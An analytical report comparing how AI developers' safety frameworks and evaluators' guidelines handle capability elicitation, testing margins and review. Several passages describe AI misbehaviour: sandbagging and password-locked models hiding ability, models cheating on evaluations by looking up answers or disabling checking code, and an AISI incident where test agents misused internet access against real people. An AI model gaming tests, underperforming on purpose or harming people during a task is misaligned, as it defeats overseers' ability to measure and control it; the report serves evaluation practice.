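Version 2.0 removed or relaxed the numbers for effort, margin and frequency, but it was stricter about what the tests had to prove. Anthropic could no longer rely on a model failing a fixed set of tests, and had to argue that the model was far enough below the threshold. Two revisions in 2025 changed the thresholds and security rules, but the changelog records no change to elicitation.

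In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy as version 3.0 and removed the elicitation clause. In version 3.4, in force since July, the company promises only that it "will put significant effort into investigating" the case for risk, for example through capability evaluations. The policy does not name an attacker to match, require fine-tuning or a helpful-only model, or set a margin for test results.

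Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, and each report must include the company's evaluations and their results. It must also publish a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. Because these are reporting duties, Anthropic could meet them by accurately describing a weak test.

Anthropic's main reason for the rewrite was that if one developer paused to put safeguards in place while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It therefore separated what it will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. It also said that it could not yet specify in much detail which evaluations would show that a model had passed a threshold.

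The argument about competition is reasonable for a promise to pause, which could make a company lose its place in the market, but it is much weaker for elicitation. Anthropic can test a helpful-only model whatever its rivals do, and doing so is a much smaller burden than pausing. The uncertainty about future evaluations is a better reason to avoid naming particular tests, but version 2.2 already allowed for that uncertainty by describing an attacker instead of a method.

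In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post about the rewrite of Anthropic's policy, Holden Karnofsky said he expected the move away from "hard commitments" to upset some people, and pointed out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic had originally committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time.

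The rules on review are stricter in some respects. Outside reviewers must understand how tests can give misleading results, and they must not depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies for revenue and reputation. They receive the Risk Report with almost no redactions and publish their view of its reasoning, so they could object to poor elicitation.

However, Anthropic has to commission such a review only if its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps to oversee the company, requests one, or if a report on a model that has crossed the threshold for automated AI research is heavily redacted. Roughly, a model crosses that threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's researchers or greatly accelerate AI progress. When no review is required, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the risk assessment is adequate. A third party also checks about once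 a year whether Anthropic followed its main procedures, but not whether its conclusions were sound.

### OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

In its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), OpenAI aimed to test the worst known case for each kind of risk. It planned to evaluate its models with tailored prompts, and also to evaluate versions fine-tuned for the particular misuse, without safeguards. It would repeat the tests whenever effective compute more than doubled or a major algorithmic breakthrough occurred.

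OpenAI revised the elicitation clause in version 2 of its Preparedness Framework, published in April 2025. Under the new clause, which METR reproduces, testers aim to measure the full capability that the adversary in OpenAI's threat model could extract. They must use the model's most capable settings and the best available scaffolds. They must also use a version of the model that almost never refuses the test questions on safety grounds, which may require training a separate one.

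These requirements are more precise than the original ones, but the promise on fine-tuning is weaker. OpenAI now says that effort should depend on the access it expects users to have, and gives fine-tuning before releasing a model's weights as an example. For a model available only through OpenAI's own service, the company no longer has to train a version for each kind of misuse.

One argument for this change is that fine-tuning can teach a model a skill that ordinary users could never bring out. But the clause is less cautious than Anthropic's version 2.2, which assumed that someone might steal the weights. A thief could fine-tune a model even if OpenAI never meant to release it.

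OpenAI regards any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what a model may later do. This principle is sound, but the framework sets no numerical margin for how far below a threshold a score must be.

*OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a critical post on the forum LessWrong, objects to another change in the second framework, which dropped the Low and Medium risk levels and kept only High and Critical. The post argues that the lower levels helped people think about how capabilities differed between models. Without them, a reader who learns only that a model is below High cannot tell whether it narrowly missed the threshold.

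OpenAI also replaced the rule about a doubling of effective compute with a list of events. The framework covers every frontier model that the company plans to release, major agents that it uses only internally, and significant changes to how an existing model can be used, such as letting customers fine-tune it. It covers these cases only if the model could plausibly reach a threshold for which OpenAI has not already documented safeguards.

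The new rule is looser for models still in training, since OpenAI no longer has to retest at each doubling. It is stricter after release, because new tools or features can make a model more dangerous without more training computation. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, another outside commentary, notes that the company plans to use cheap, scalable tests alongside less frequent "Deep Dives". How well this works therefore depends partly on whether the cheap tests can show when a deeper one is needed.

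An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews and approves the threat models. Testers have to match the adversary in the threat model, so this group in effect decides how hard they must try to elicit the model's capabilities.

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) says the revision focuses more sharply on the most important risks, strengthens the requirements for safeguards and gives clearer guidance on evaluation. The guidance on elicitation is clearer, but that alone does not justify asking for less fine-tuning.

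Version 2 appears to remain in force. In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that, after expert assessments and a few days of internal tests, it could not rule out Critical hacking capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. Treating a capability as possible until the evidence rules it out fits the idea that a test score is only a lower bound on what a model can do.

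### Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0*, from May 2024, gave the most exact timing and margins of the company's four versions. The company aimed to test its models at every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning. It would design its early warning tests so that a model would pass them before it came within one of these intervals of a threshold.

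Under the first version of DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, a model's capabilities included any that resulted from "reasonably foreseeable" fine-tuning and scaffolding. The framework did not yet promise state-of-the-art elicitation, which it listed as future work. One critic's post on the Effective Altruism Forum was titled *DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is weak and unambitious*.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* (2025) committed the company only to testing "regularly". It kept the idea of a safety buffer but removed the figures. It also replaced the reference to foreseeable fine-tuning with a statement that the company would "seek to equip" models with appropriate scaffolding and other augmentations, to help it assess the systems that people were likely to build with them.

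This loosened the framework on margins and frequency, and arguably on effort. An attack may be foreseeable even if it is an unlikely product, so a tester could follow the new wording without trying every method the old definition covered. The review rules became more concrete, because Google DeepMind named three internal councils that might approve its response when a model came close to a threshold.

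Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.0* (2025) kept the sentence on scaffolding. It required a risk assessment before a new frontier model's first external release, and another whenever a later version had meaningful new capabilities or performed materially better. Flynn, King and Dragan (2025), who announced the revision for the company, called it the most comprehensive approach yet and said it covered more kinds of risk and refined the assessment process.

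In version 3.0, Google DeepMind also acknowledged that other people might put significantly more effort into eliciting capabilities than it puts into assessing risk, so its evaluations had to be conservative. It made an exception for the ability to automate AI research, because it did not expect anyone else to try much harder to elicit that ability than it does. It can also assess that ability by looking at how much its models are speeding up its own work. The possibility that others will try harder is a good reason for a wide margin on hacking and weapons tests, but the framework does not specify the size of that margin.

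Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (April 2026) adds "inference compute", such as a larger token budget, to the list of things testers should seek to apply. It also ties elicitation to specific threat scenarios. Both changes are small improvements. For example, a tester who ignored token budgets would now find it harder to claim to have followed the framework.

Other changes in version 3.1 are looser:

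- **Retesting.** A later version of a model needs a full assessment only if it is materially more capable and Google also believes that the increase could undermine its reasons for accepting the risk. Under version 3.0, a material increase in performance was enough.
- **Margins.** If a model reaches an alert threshold but still seems far from the dangerous level, the company may respond by moving the alert threshold.
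- **Review.** An "appropriate governance function" makes the decisions, and the framework no longer names the councils.

Moving an alert threshold can be sensible, because the original may have been too cautious. But the company would be relying on its own estimate of how far away the danger is, and poor elicitation makes that estimate unreliable.

Google's list of changes for version 3.1 mentions "more detail" on risk management but none of these three points. A GovAI researcher, writing in a personal capacity in *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, considers the update an improvement overall. The researcher particularly likes a new set of lower thresholds, which trigger an assessment before a risk becomes severe, but criticises the governance section for not explaining who can block a release, and the framework as a whole for not saying clearly when outside experts would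 take part.

### The three current promises compared

The table shows what each company's latest framework requires.

| Question | Anthropic (version 3.4) | OpenAI (version 2) | Google DeepMind (version 3.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose effort to match | Nobody's; "significant effort" | The adversary in its threat model | Likely uses of the model, in light of threat scenarios |
| Fine-tuning | No requirement | Depends on users' access, for example if it will release the weights | No explicit requirement |
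| Helpful-only model | No requirement | A version with almost no safety refusals | No explicit requirement |
| Margin | None for test results | No figure; treats results as a lower bound | Alert thresholds slightly below the dangerous level |
| Repeat tests | No testing interval; Risk Reports every three to six months | New frontier models and significant changes | First release, then material increases that could undermine the case for accepting the risk |
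| Review | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer; outsiders in some cases | Internal Safety Advisory Group | Unnamed internal function |

The companies' promises would apply differently to the invented hacking test, in which the release version of a model refused 12 of 100 tasks and 25 attempts reached a cap of 2 million tokens. If OpenAI had run the test, it would have broken its own framework, since 12% is not a negligible refusal rate. Google DeepMind could argue that it had sought to apply an appropriate amount of computation, and a critic would have trouble proving otherwise. Under Anthropic's current policy, a critic would have to argue that the company had not made a significant effort. Anthropic would clearly have breached version 2.2 of its policy, because it had promised to test models without the safety training that causes refusals.

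### Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI

Microsoft has one of the strongest elicitation clauses among the twelve frameworks that METR compared in December 2025. It promises "concerted efforts" to elicit capabilities and lists methods such as fine-tuning on the tested capability, improving prompts, running several agents together and connecting the tools that most improve performance. Testers must extrapolate from what the model can do with their own resources to what it could do with those of the people in each threat scenario. They can either fine-tune the model or improve its prompts and scaffolds, so the clause does not strictly require them to train it.

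Amazon promises "maximal capability evaluations" to find the outer limits of what its models can do. The clause does not specify how hard testers should try or which methods they should use. Amazon tests models during training, before release, and before any major update that could meaningfully improve their abilities.

The July 2025 version of Meta's *Frontier AI Framework*, listed in Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025), based elicitation on the likely attacker. Meta would prepare the tested model to account for tools and scaffolding that a particular attacker could find and use. It could also consider the attacker's budget and barriers such as the need for laboratory access. This approach is realistic, but it lets a developer justify a weaker test by assuming a poorer attacker.

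Meta has since published a successor, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, which also covers loss of control. It calls for safeguards when a model would "substantially contribute" to a threat scenario, whereas the older framework's most serious threshold applied only if a model would "uniquely enable" one. The new test is stricter because a model can contribute substantially to an attack that other tools would also have made possible.

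xAI had no elicitation clause in METR's comparison. Its framework relies heavily on numerical limits, but these mostly measure how the model behaves with its safeguards on. For instance, xAI will release a model if it answers fewer than one in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry. Like China's test of refusals, this checks safeguards but shows very little about the ability behind them.

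Some smaller developers still set numerical schedules for evaluations. Naver, a South Korean company, aims to evaluate its systems for loss of control every quarter, or sooner if performance has increased sixfold. Its schedule resembles those that Anthropic and Google DeepMind abandoned.

### Chinese developers

Leading Chinese developers have published much less. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025) found no public safety framework from DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba Cloud in November 2025. A month later, METR's list of twelve published policies included none from a Chinese developer.

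These companies may still test for dangerous capabilities, but they have made no public promise that outsiders can use to judge their elicitation. This matters particularly for DeepSeek and Alibaba because they release the weights of many of their models, which lets attackers fine-tune those models freely.

### Dropped promises and the EU Code

A company can remove a promise from its safety framework and still have a similar duty under another document. Anthropic now separates its legal obligations from its Responsible Scaling Policy, which it describes as a voluntary framework that may meet some legal requirements but does not try to cover them all. For California's SB 53, it has published a Frontier Compliance Framework. The state enforces the framework that a company adopts under that law, so this document probably matters more to California's Attorney General than the Responsible Scaling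 Policy does.

OpenAI has also published a separate framework for its obligations in California and the EU, according to the GovAI researcher. The researcher thinks the separation is unnecessary and tentatively welcomes Google DeepMind's decision to keep a single document. When a company has several documents, readers have to check all of them to find out whether it has dropped a promise or only moved it.

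The Code of Practice replaces part of what the companies removed from their elicitation promises. All three have signed it, so they must use at least state-of-the-art elicitation techniques and match the abilities of potential misusers. Anthropic therefore still has a duty close to the one it deleted from its own policy. But it now explains how it met that duty mainly in a confidential Model Report, while anyone could have compared version 2.2 of its policy with its published test results.

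The Code also requires updates at least every six months for the most capable models, which partly makes up for the lost testing intervals. It has no equivalent of Anthropic's 1% rule or the sixfold buffers, both of which the companies dropped completely.

When Anthropic announced that it intended to sign the Code, it praised the Code's principles of transparency, safety and accountability, and presented it as an example of flexible safety standards. Google DeepMind has adopted some language similar to the Code's in its framework. The framework provides for reassessing a model if an increase in capability could "materially undermine" the reasons for accepting the risk, which closely resembles the Code's rule on updating a Model Report. But its promise to "seek to apply appropriate" scaffolding and computation is much weaker than the Code's duty to use at least the state of the art.

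On 31 July 2026, two days before the Commission gained its enforcement powers, Daws (2026) reported in *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* that OpenAI had outlined how its work on safety, security and transparency aligned with the Code. This was OpenAI's own account, and the AI Office does not have to accept it.

As written, OpenAI's elicitation clause fits the Code fairly well. Both require testers to match a realistic misuser, and the framework's requirement to use the best available scaffolds is close to the Code's standard. Limiting fine-tuning does not automatically breach the Code, which mentions fine-tuning only as an example.

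OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* matches the Code less closely on sandbagging. The Code requires state-of-the-art techniques to minimise deception during tests. The framework lists sandbagging among its "Research Categories", which are areas that could cause severe harm but do not yet meet its criteria for full tracking. To comply with the Code, OpenAI would have to do more about sandbagging in its tests than the framework clearly promises.

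xAI had no elicitation clause of its own in December 2025, but it has signed the Code's safety chapter and so accepted the EU's standard. Meta had a clause but refused to sign, so the AI Office would have to judge Meta's tests against the AI Act, whose wording is much less detailed.

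## What do independent evaluators and government institutes count as good elicitation?

Developers' safety frameworks mostly describe how much effort testers should make. Outside evaluators and government institutes give more practical advice on how to set up a test, what to do when a model fails a task and what to record. METR published a detailed procedure in 2024. AISI, the US standards agency NIST and an international network of government institutes have since published advice too.

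### METR's procedure

METR (2024) wrote its guidelines mainly for tests of agents that carry out long tasks on their own. It wanted a score that shows what a model could do after a moderate amount of further elicitation, without testers doing all of that work first. One reason was that a dishonest developer could train a model to fail a test's particular tasks while keeping most of the underlying ability, which is harder to get away with if testers actively try to improve the model. In the accompanying protocol, METR (2024) suggests that the same advice could help with any evaluation that depends on a model's capabilities.

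Testers start with basic elicitation. They fine-tune the model to follow instructions and use tools, and put it in the best scaffold available. At a minimum, the agent must be able to reason step by step, run commands and see the output, and manage tasks too long for it to read at once. If testers have several versions of the model or scaffold, they should use whichever performs best. The agent should also be no worse than the previous generation of models at basic skills, such as keeping to a tool's format.

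The team then runs the agent on a development set of tasks, looks for the most important causes of failure and tries to fix them. It repeats this until it has fixed every failure that is easy to fix and addressed all the other major types. METR also lets the team stop if it has addressed the five biggest causes and new types of failure keep appearing.

The team then runs the agent on a separate test set, which produces the reported score. If a failure is easy to fix, testers can still fix the problem and rerun the task, repair the error and let the agent continue from that point, or count the attempt as a success.

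### Spurious failures, real failures and tradeoffs

METR calls a failure spurious if it has little to do with the model's underlying ability and would disappear with a small amount of training, a better scaffold or a bug fix. The same fix should also work on nearly all other tasks. Ethical refusals are spurious by this definition. So are failures caused by faulty code cutting off the task instructions, or by the agent submitting an unchecked answer with most of its token budget left.

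A real failure has no obvious fix. For example, the model may reason wrongly about a difficult technical concept, or struggle to use information from earlier in a long task. METR also describes tradeoffs, where a fix that helps on one kind of task could hurt on another. An agent that runs out of tokens because it checks every step too carefully would probably do better on long tasks if it were less careful, but worse on tasks where a single mistake means failure.

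Testers must correct every spurious failure, including those that first appear on the test set. They must make a "good-faith best effort" to remove real failures on the development set, but any that remain on the test set count against the model. They can treat tradeoffs as either spurious or real failures, but they can leave some uncorrected only if they tried to fix the most important ones during development.

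Where evaluators draw the line between spurious and real failures can change a score substantially, so METR offers some signs that a failure is spurious and comes from a model's habits. An attentive person without specialist knowledge could spot and correct the failure, and a model such as GPT-4 could learn to identify examples. The model also errs in the same direction each time. An agent that always underestimates how hard a task is has a bad habit, while one that errs in both directions probably has poor judgement.

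METR counts bugs as spurious failures, with one exception. If a browsing tool fails to display part of a particular website, METR treats this as a weakness of the agent, because extra code for that site would help with few other tasks.

In the invented hacking test, the model refused 12 tasks and ran out of tokens on 25. The refusals are plainly spurious, but the unfinished attempts are harder to classify. They result from a bug if someone set the token limit by mistake, and look more like a tradeoff if the agent wasted a generous budget. METR's categories do not clearly cover a token limit that the testers chose deliberately but that was too low. The instruction to use the best available scaffold helps a little, because METR expects developers' agents to make use of extra computation, but it does not specify how much computation to allow. A developer could therefore classify its failures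 carefully and still hide much of the model's ability by setting a small budget.

### Checks on the testers

Much of METR's advice is about how to tell whether the elicitation went wrong. An agent should solve nearly all the easiest tasks and almost none of the hardest, so a low score on easy tasks suggests poor elicitation. Widely varying scores on a single task are another warning sign. In METR's example, an agent scores 0, 9, 1, 2, 0 and 8 out of 10, which might mean that a tool sometimes crashes or that a lucky guess earns high marks. If the agent does much better on the development set than on the test set, the team may have tuned it too closely to the development tasks.

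METR also watches for manipulation. Testers have some discretion over which attempts to exclude or repeat, but they should not use it to lower the total score. A score that drops significantly after reruns is evidence of manipulation.

Another check is to apply the whole procedure to a model whose abilities are well known and see whether the score is reasonable. METR suggests a harder version with a "password-locked" model, which a developer has trained to act less capable unless given a password. If the testers' elicitation works, the model should score the same with or without the password. METR did not make this a firm requirement, but it is one of the few checks that measure elicitation directly, because the testers know how much ability there is to find.

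At the end, the testers read every test attempt that fell short of the best possible result and write down why the agent failed. An outside reviewer can compare these explanations with the transcripts, the full records of what the agent did. For each remaining failure, the reviewer looks for a legitimate reason the team left it uncorrected, such as having tried and failed to fix it on the development set.

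The testers also declare that they know of no easy way to improve performance dramatically and that any safety margin they used is wide enough. For the first declaration, METR requires them to vouch only that no known approach would predictably bring a large gain. They don't have to rule out that another team trying 100 strategies might find one that works within a week. Ideally, a second team would later try to beat their score.

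METR had not yet used this method for a full evaluation when it published the guidelines, and it described its recommendations as "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses". In its *Resources*, METR labelled the material version 0.1 and warned that finding and correcting failures at test time could take a lot of work. When METR tested OpenAI's o1 models, ten days of access was not enough to resolve the spurious failures. METR could not confidently put an upper bound on what the models could do, partly because many of the remaining failures looked fixable.

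Some of the advice is also out of date. Developers now routinely sell models that reason step by step and run commands, so meeting METR's minimum for a scaffold no longer distinguishes careful testers from careless ones. The sorting of failures is less dated because it doesn't depend on a particular technique.

### The UK AI Security Institute

AISI found that elicitation methods were often inconsistent and transferred poorly between models and tasks, which made it hard to build on earlier results. In 2025 it spent two months standardising how its teams run elicitation experiments and published the resulting checklist. Under the checklist, researchers set a baseline, decide on the type of analysis and run a small pilot. They also have to keep information about the test tasks out of the material they use for tuning.

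The checklist also covers what AISI calls craftsmanship. Researchers should find and fix "egregious failures", make sure the agent uses its tools properly, and exhaust the prompting techniques that could improve its performance. The last requirement is demanding but has no clear endpoint, because a team can always write another prompt. AISI treats the more intuitive parts of this work as evolving norms and has assigned a working group to coordinate them.

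AISI's researchers report the methods that failed as well as those that worked. They do this mainly to avoid repeating one another's experiments, but a regulator could also use these records to tell whether a team had tried a method or skipped it.

AISI has since given more attention to computation. After experimenting with larger token budgets, it said in July 2026 that estimates of a new model's cyber risks should always be interpreted in light of the computing budget used to produce them. It also warned that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive", as MLex reports in *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026).

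To limit the expense, AISI released a tool called optstop, which keeps a test running where the results are uncertain and stops it where the estimates are precise or stable enough. Testers can use it to decide how many attempts they need with a given set-up, but not to find out whether a better set-up exists, so a very precise score of 30% could still be far below what the model can do.

A security incident has complicated AISI's own elicitation. AISI had given agents internet access during a hacking test because an attacker would have it, and in a few attempts the agents used that access against real people. AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests. By 1 October it had tightened internet access, begun monitoring tests in real time and reassessed its test design, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). Because such controls can lower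 an agent's score, testers should report them with the result.

On 12 October 2026, AISI published *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*, broader guidance on the practices it thinks developers most urgently need, particularly for risks that arise while a model is still in development. AISI hopes to work with developers on best practice that could later inform formal technical standards, and says explicitly that it is not trying to impose requirements on them. For now, the checklist remains AISI's more direct contribution to elicitation.

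### NIST's draft and the international network

NIST published a draft guide, AI 800-2, in January 2026 and took comments until the end of March. It covers automated benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks that software can score. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* explains that the guide's practices are voluntary and preliminary, and that such benchmarks cannot serve every purpose of an evaluation. They are most useful to organisations that are short of time, expertise or money.

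NIST asked commenters which of its practices were established and which were emerging. The distinction matters under the EU Code of Practice, which treats the state of the art as going beyond best practice. If even NIST was unsure how to classify a practice, the AI Office may struggle to prove that a developer should have known.

In July 2026 the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science completed *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, a guide that builds on NIST's draft. The guide is mainly for outside evaluators who run existing tests. It describes elicitation as an experimental process in which testers change the prompt or settings, see what happens and try again. NIST's draft calls the same work "performance optimisation". The network's ten members include the UK, the United States and the EU, so the AI Office could reasonably treat the guide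 as evidence of what specialists accept.

The network's most specific advice is to divide the tasks into three separate sets. Testers use a small exploratory set of perhaps two to five tasks to see how the model behaves. They then try different prompts and settings on a tuning set, which typically contains 70–80% of the tasks, and use the remaining 20–30% only for the final score. According to the network, tuning on the same tasks used for the reported score is one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation.

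Splitting a small test this way makes the final score less precise. If testers have 100 tasks and hold back 25 for the final set, a score of 60% on those 25 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 41% to 79%. A final set of 100 tasks would narrow the interval to about 50% to 70%, but testers would need 400 tasks in all to keep the same proportions. The network acknowledges that its percentages are a rule of thumb and that the number of tasks in each set usually matters more.

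Testers should record each change they make, why they made it, and how it affected the results. They should also keep the settings they discarded. The guide covers details a less experienced team might miss, such as which company hosts the model. Some hosts save money by limiting how much text a model can read or by storing its weights less precisely, and either can weaken the model. The network therefore advises testers to compare early results with the developer's published scores and investigate any large difference.

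The network says testers should elicit a model's capabilities to the level that their purpose requires, which is not always the model's upper limit. For a customer service product, it may be the model's ordinary performance. According to AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, the members had already agreed on this by February, and also that every report should describe the elicitation behind each evaluation. A developer testing for dangerous capabilities could not use this flexibility to justify a weak test, because the purpose of such testing is to find out what a determined user could achieve.

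A more serious limitation for dangerous capabilities is that the guide does not directly cover agents that use tools over many steps, though many of its practices would apply to them. For agent evaluations, it refers readers to other sources, including METR's 2024 protocol, and lists further best practices that METR published in 2025. For studies of how much a model helps a person, it points to *Preliminary suggestions for rigorous GPAI model evaluations* (2025), by Paskov and three colleagues at the research organisation RAND. According to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the network's next guidance will pay particular attention to agents.

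### Where the guidelines agree and conflict

The table compares the three sets of advice that deal with elicitation in most detail. The network's column also reflects much of NIST's draft.

| Subject | METR's guidelines (2024) | AISI's approach (2025–26) | The network's guide (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task splits | Development and test sets, ideally with separate training tasks | No leakage between tuning and test data | Exploratory, tuning and evaluation sets |
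| Effort across models | Best version of each agent; trial of the procedure on a known model | Consistent methods and report formats across its teams | Same scoring for all models; prompts may differ |
| Computation | Best available scaffold, with no figure | Interpret results in light of the budget | Report reasoning effort and number of attempts |
| Transcripts | Read every attempt that fell short | Find and fix egregious failures | Read failures and oddities, with automated checks for large tests |
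| When to stop | All easy fixes made, and all major causes or the top five addressed | When prompting techniques are exhausted | No rule for elicitation |
| Documentation | Reason for each failure, warning signs and a signed-off declaration | Positive and negative results | Every change and its effect, discarded settings and full logs |

All three want testers to keep tuning separate from final scoring and to investigate failures instead of just counting them. They also expect the set-up to suit the model. A prompt that works well on one model may work badly on another, so giving both the same prompt can be unfair. The network requires identical scoring but lets testers adapt the prompts when they want to know what each model can do.

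Neither METR nor the network requires testers to spend the same number of hours on every model, so comparisons between models can be biased. A developer could spend three months improving last year's model and a week on its successor, then truthfully report similar scores. This comparison could support a claim under the EU Code that the new model is "similarly safe". METR requires testers to use the best-performing version of a model, but that helps only if the team has made a good one.

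The guidelines conflict most clearly over failures that testers discover on the final set of tasks. METR wants testers to correct every spurious failure, including a model's bad habits, such as using only a few of the available tools. The network lets testers fix bugs and repeat the affected part of a test, but expects them to have finished tuning by then. Under its rules, writing a prompt to correct a bad habit would count as tuning, so a team that did this after reading the final transcripts would need fresh tasks.

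The network's approach is better for comparing products because it prevents testers from adapting a model to the tasks that determine its score. METR's approach makes more sense for a capability threshold. It may overstate what a model can do and lead to unnecessary safeguards, but underestimating a dangerous model could put it on sale without the safeguards it needs.

Testers can also overestimate a model because it cheats. AISI found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. A model might look up the answer online or disable the code that checks its work. The network recommends searching transcripts for such behaviour. METR sets a higher bar for removing a suspicious success than for removing a failure, because a company could otherwise call inconvenient successes spurious. Testers should change and rerun a task only if it has a clear bug or if people who try it again find it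 significantly easier than the original human testers did.

### How much is enough?

METR comes closest to offering a usable stopping rule, but the rule depends on how a team counts causes. A team that treats errors in the browser, the command line and the file editor as separate causes could use three of its five causes on closely related problems. The rule also does not require the score to level off. A team could address all the major causes at 2 million tokens per attempt even if allowing 10 million would still raise the score substantially.

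The other advice is less specific about how much elicitation is enough. AISI has not set a standard token budget, and the network notes that evaluators have not settled whether a cheaper version of a test counts as good practice. In February the network asked which measures evaluators should prioritise in elicitation, and in July it still described priorities for evaluators with limited resources as an open question.

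AISI's July announcement summarises a way to set priorities suggested by INESIA, France's evaluation institute. Evaluators first work out what decision their results will inform and which results would change it. They can then start with light tests and go further only if those raise a concern. This is sensible as long as the team has some reason to trust the light tests, such as their use of a generous token budget on a small sample of tasks.

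### An invented example: 15 tool errors

Suppose an agent attempts 100 tasks and fails 40, 15 of them after an error in one of its tools. If the capability threshold is a 70% success rate, whether the agent reaches it depends on how the testers treat those 15 tasks.

| Treatment of the 15 tasks | Score | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Leave them as failures | 60% | A better tool would have made no difference |
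| Count them as successes | 75% | The agent would have solved them all |
| Fix the tool and rerun them | 60–75% | Nothing in advance; the result decides |
| Repair each error and let the agent continue | 60–75% | The agent's earlier work is still usable |
| Drop them from the test | 60/85, or about 71% | They are as hard as the other 85 |

Rerunning the 15 tasks gives the most direct answer. The agent needs to solve 10 of them to reach the threshold. If it solves them at the same rate as the other 85, it will average between 10 and 11 successes but fall short of 10 about a quarter of the time by chance, so the network's advice to run several trials of each task is especially useful here. Tool errors may also be more common on long, difficult tasks, in which case the agent would probably solve fewer of the 15. This possibility is also the main objection to dropping the tasks, which neither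 METR nor the network suggests as a remedy for a tool error.

Under METR's guidelines, the testers would first have to find out what caused each error. If a bug made the tool crash, all 15 failures would be spurious and the testers could not leave the score at 60%. If the browser failed on 15 different websites for 15 different reasons, the errors would be closer to a tradeoff. The testers could then leave them as failures, as long as they had tried to fix the most important ones on the development set. They would also have to explain the other 25 failures, in case some were spurious too.

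Testers using AISI's checklist would ask much the same question, since it covers both egregious failures and the proper use of tools. AISI's researchers would also record any repair that did not help. The network would expect the testers to document the fault, consider whether to rerun the affected tasks and note what they changed. If the faulty tool was available throughout the test, it may also have slowed the agent on tasks it eventually solved, so rerunning all 100 tasks would give a cleaner result.

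The 60 successes need checking as well. If the agent found the answers to five of them online, the raw score falls to 55%, and solving the other 15 tasks could raise it to at most 70%.

The network describes preregistration, in which researchers agree on their methods before they begin, as best practice. For this test, the team could decide in advance to count tool errors as successes unless a rerun shows otherwise. It could not then choose whichever way of counting them gives the more convenient score. This rule could also save some work. If the threshold were 90%, the agent would fall 15 points short even with every tool error counted as a success, so the team might reasonably spend its time on the other 25 failures instead of on reruns.

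## Whose effort should a developer's elicitation match?

A developer can decide when to stop eliciting by comparing its effort with someone else's. It could match the people most likely to misuse the model, the product ordinary customers use, the best technique anyone knows, or the best technique anyone will find before the next assessment. The EU Code sets both misusers and expected use as benchmarks for signatories, while OpenAI's framework starts from the adversary and Google DeepMind's from likely uses.

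### The likely misuser

Developers test for dangerous capabilities because someone might misuse them, so the obvious approach is to match elicitation to that person's skill and budget. AISI does this, distinguishing attackers by their ability to apply elicitation techniques, their expertise in the subject and their access to computing power. Testing with a method that no plausible attacker could use may lead to unnecessary safeguards.

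A developer can make its test easier by assuming an attacker with few resources, but even such an attacker may achieve a lot. In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) gave an imaginary attacker an open model and eight GPU-hours, equivalent to running one high-end chip for eight hours. The attacker could repeat attempts, allow longer runs, or have the model rewrite its own prompts, redesign its workflow and train on its own successes. These methods raised the model's success rate on tasks from a high-school hacking competition by more than 40% relative to its starting score.

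Wei and colleagues propose fixing a computing budget and testing how far an adversary could get with it. This partly answers the objection, because a regulator can dispute a budget more easily than a description of a typical criminal. How far the adversary gets also depends on the target. A hacker who has copied a program can attack it as often as the budget allows, but a login page may lock the account after a few failures.

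### The ordinary customer's product

Testing the product shows what a model can do for its users. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that much of the recent improvement in real-world ability came from coding products such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. It criticises METR for testing models in its own scaffold instead of in these products.

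However, a product that suits customers may not get the highest score from a model. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compared the two products with METR's own scaffolds and found no significant difference. With Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Code beat METR's scaffold in 50.7% of resampled results. With GPT-5, Codex did so in 14.5%. People mostly use these products interactively, while METR's tasks require the model to work alone, and GPT-5 in Codex sometimes finished by offering more help even though there was no user.

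The product is still useful as a minimum, because a developer can hardly claim that a model lacks an ability customers already use. The sensible approach is to test both the product and at least one scaffold built for autonomous work, and use the higher score.

### The best technique known to anyone

Once a technique is public, a developer cannot safely assume that attackers will ignore it. The choice of technique can also make a large difference. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) ran five models in three scaffolds on tasks that involve web research and reading files. Changing the scaffold changed Claude Opus 4.7's score on the harder tasks by 28 percentage points, or by 14 if attempts spoiled by a software fault count as failures. Some of the gap may come from the simplest scaffold having different tools. The most capable models were not consistently less sensitive to the scaffold,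 and no scaffold was best for every model, so a developer has to try several.

*AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models*, another LessWrong post, drew the objection that the most capable version does not yet exist at release, because people later build better scaffolds. The reply was that this is true, but companies sometimes have specialised internal versions and do not seem to test those either.

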